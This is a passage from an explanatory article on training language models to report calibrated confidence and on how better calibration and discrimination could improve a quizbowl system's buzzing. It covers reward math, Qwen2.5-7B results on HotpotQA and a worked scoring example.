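(1 if right, 0 if wrong) − (confidence − outcome)²

If an answer has a true chance *p* of being right and the model reports *q*, the average reward is *p* − [*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²], which simplifies to *p*² − (*q* − *p*)². This is highest when the model reports *p*. The average reward is then *p*², so it is always higher for an answer that is more likely to be right.

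Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, an answer with a 70% chance of being right, given with 70% confidence, would average −0.21, while a deliberately absurd answer given with 0% confidence would score zero, the highest possible score. Some other proper scoring rules have this problem even when combined with a point for being right. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, averages 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, still below the absurd answer's zero.

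The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each came with several paragraphs of text, but in two-thirds of cases they had removed some or all of the relevant ones, so the model had to notice when evidence was missing. The table compares the result with the ordinary reward for right answers:

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA / new sets | ECE, HotpotQA / new sets | AUROC, HotpotQA / new sets |
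|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 40% / 53% | 53 / 40 | 0.54 / 0.54 |
| Ordinary reward | 63% / 54% | 37 / 46 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| Ordinary reward, separate predictor | 63% / 54% | 7 / 24 | 0.66 / 0.58 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62% / 56% | 3 / 21 | 0.69 / 0.68 |

The model kept nearly all its accuracy, and its discrimination barely fell on new sets, where the separate predictor did much worse. Its calibration carried over less well, with an error of 21 points. That is less than half the error from ordinary training, but larger than the gap that made Das and Provath's system look overconfident in competition. The model's confidences in contradictory answers also still added up to more than 100% on new sets.

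Part of the improvement comes from reasoning about uncertainty before giving a confidence score. When the model was told to skip this step, its ECE rose to 9 points on HotpotQA and 26 on the new sets. But asking the ordinarily trained model to reason about its uncertainty only reduced its ECE to 34 and 39 points, so the reward matters more than the prompt.

The choice of training questions matters too. When the model was trained on mathematics instead, ECE was 10 points on mathematics and 25 elsewhere, and AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.60. A version first trained on 500 examples of written uncertainty analysis was better calibrated, but its accuracy on other subjects was about 9 points lower than with ordinary training. The new sets in both studies mix easy and hard questions, so their averages don't show how well the training works as questions get harder.

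### What would improve buzzing

A remedy that only rescales confidence won't win a quizbowl team more points on tossups if the system's designers have already chosen a good threshold for buzzing. If 90% becomes 72% and the designers lower the threshold to match, the system buzzes at exactly the same moments. Its human teammates would see a more accurate confidence, which could help them on bonuses.

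To buzz better, a system needs more confidence in its right guesses relative to its wrong ones. Suppose at some clue in 100 tossups, a system buzzes with 40 right guesses and 25 wrong ones. With 10 points for each right answer and a 5-point penalty for each wrong one, it scores 275 points. If better discrimination removes ten wrong buzzes and no right ones, it scores 325, and its team gets to hear more of those ten questions.

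Rescaling could help if it used a different curve for each part of the question. Models tend to be more overconfident on hard questions, so a stated confidence of 90% may correspond to a 50% chance of being correct on the opening clue and an 85% chance near the end. Separate curves would make the system wait longer early in the question without delaying its later answers, which no single threshold can do.

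The improvement would also have to hold on unfinished questions, where several answers still fit. Damani and colleagues' training with missing paragraphs comes closest to this. DINCO might catch mistakes such as confusing Frodo with Bilbo, since both names would probably appear among the alternatives with high confidence. But the system would have to produce and rate the alternatives again at every clue. Confidence must also stay steady between clues, so that random fluctuations don't trigger a buzz.

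The studies of these remedies used complete questions, with no opponents and no choice of when to answer. The nearest evidence from quizbowl is Rodriguez and colleagues' learned buzzer, which shows how much a system can gain from better timing, but its guesses came from a much earlier kind of system. Das and Provath used one remedy in competition, the instruction to distrust isolated numbers, but didn't measure its effect there.
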